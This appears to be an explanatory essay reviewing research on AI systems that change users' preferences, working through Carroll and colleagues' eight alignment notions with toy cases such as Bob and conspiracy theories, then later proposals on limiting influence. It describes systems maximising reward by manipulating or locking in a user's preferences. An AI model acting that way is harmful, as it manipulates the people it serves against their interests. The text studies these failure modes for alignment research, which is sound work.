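In one of their examples, a system can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to normal. The paper gives these rewards for a mathematically identical case:

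| | System leaves Bob alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Judged by Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob judges each step by the preferences he has at that step. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 and showing him conspiracy theories earns $-100 + 100 = 0$. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and showing him conspiracy theories earns 100, so the system shows him conspiracy theories. Over $H$ steps, the totals are $10H$ and $100H - 200$. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of cases in which a person can change from one set of preferences to another but not back. If the new preferences allow a higher average reward than the old ones, a system with a long enough horizon will change the person's preferences.

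If everything is scored by Bob's final preferences, converting him scores 100 and not converting him scores 10, even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to standard training on annotators' judgements, since annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. The comparison also applies to thanks, hearts and thumbs ratings.

If the original Bob judges every outcome, the system doesn't try to change him. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when training began, the system keeps him that way, and would convert him back if he lost interest on his own. Asking him again from time to time what he wants might not help, because he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

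Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment. The third column shows what each would do with an initially ordinary Bob over three or more steps:

| Notion | Who judges | Bob's case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Converts him | Rewards profitable changes to the user |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Converts him | Ignores earlier objections |
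| Initial reward | The user at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The user as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Can still cause harmful changes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Leaves him alone | Rules out helpful influence |
| Myopic reward | The current user, one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Can favour clickbait |
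| Privileged reward | One version chosen in advance | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version the user could become | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD stands for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. It allows a policy only if every possible version of the user considers it at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it rejects any that could be improved for one version without making another worse off.

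### Why no notion wins

Judging outcomes by the user's original preferences doesn't always remove a system's reason to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man named Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to pursue it, but once he is a poet, he hates it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he then rates every day at −10.

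The natural-shifts notion fails here too, because without the assistant Derek would have kept his ambition. Carroll and colleagues list path-specific objectives as an implicit version of this notion. The failure is consistent with the proof that such objectives remove the control incentive, because the assistant gains nothing from Derek's change of heart, which is a side effect of making him a poet. Carroll and colleagues include such side effects in their broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it changes how the person's preferences develop.

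The two cautious objectives, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, avoid these harms mainly by having the system do very little. In four of the paper's five examples, the best behaviour under ParetoUD is the same as the system's inactive default. A tutor or a therapy chatbot is supposed to change people, so a rule against influence would remove much of its value.

The paper's most persuasive argument compares Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised, she is glad of them and wishes the trainer would nudge her whenever she is tired. Her rewards and preference changes are the same as Bob's, so any rule based only on these has to treat the two alike, even though many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and would at least consider nudging Diana.

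A fair objection is that the model leaves out what distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument partly depends on such omissions, but reply that a company would struggle to collect all the morally relevant facts, especially as rewards, for a system that talks to people about everything.

Rewards from different versions of a person may not be comparable, which is a problem for one possible defence of real-time reward. The defence is that if conversion is so terrible, ordinary Bob should have rated it far below −100. But Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own rating in response, and the two could keep outbidding each other forever.

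The examples are tiny, and the researchers chose the numbers. The examples prove that each notion can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real users. The model also assumes that the system knows how every version of a person would judge its actions, which no company knows. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either be very cautious or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends and relatives whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

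### Limits on influence instead of neutrality

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that designers will have to make this decision. They regard influence on preferences as normal and unavoidable, and criticise ParetoUD for collapsing into inaction. Their criticism slightly overstates the problem, because ParetoUD rules out inaction whenever another policy is better for one version of the user and no worse for the rest. But such policies may be rare when the versions disagree strongly.

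Their alternative is to let a system pursue its estimate of a person's well-being within limits on how it may change that person. One limit concerns inner coherence. People have short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of identity and deeper values, and the system may not create too much conflict between them. If $D_t$ measures the conflict at time $t$, the requirement is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_t \le \varepsilon$$

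where $\gamma$ sets how much later conflict counts and $\varepsilon$ is the most that the designers will tolerate. Another limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person should not regret the whole course of events when looking back at the end.

Alice's case shows why these two limits are not enough. Her wish for fast food conflicts with her goal of eating well, and an assistant can end the conflict by talking her out of the goal, which she would not regret afterward. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, and preventing this outcome would depend mostly on that limit. Someone would still have to decide how large a shift to allow. Their paper is a theoretical sketch, so it offers no evidence about how such limits would work in practice.

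An assistant that follows a user's earlier values too closely may pull the user back towards them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models people who each have a personal assistant that keeps a record of their past values. The more closely the assistant follows this record, the stronger the pull. This effect was built into the model, so it isn't a finding about real assistants, but it is a plausible risk for an assistant with a long memory, and for any objective that uses the user's initial disposition as its default.

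People's judgements also change for reasons unrelated to an assistant. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied how people's moral preferences changed over time and found different causes in different people. Some had begun to consider fewer factors. It argues that designers should respond differently to different causes. A company that sees only that a user has started to give more thumbs-up ratings cannot tell whether the user has learned something, stopped reading carefully, or been influenced by the assistant.
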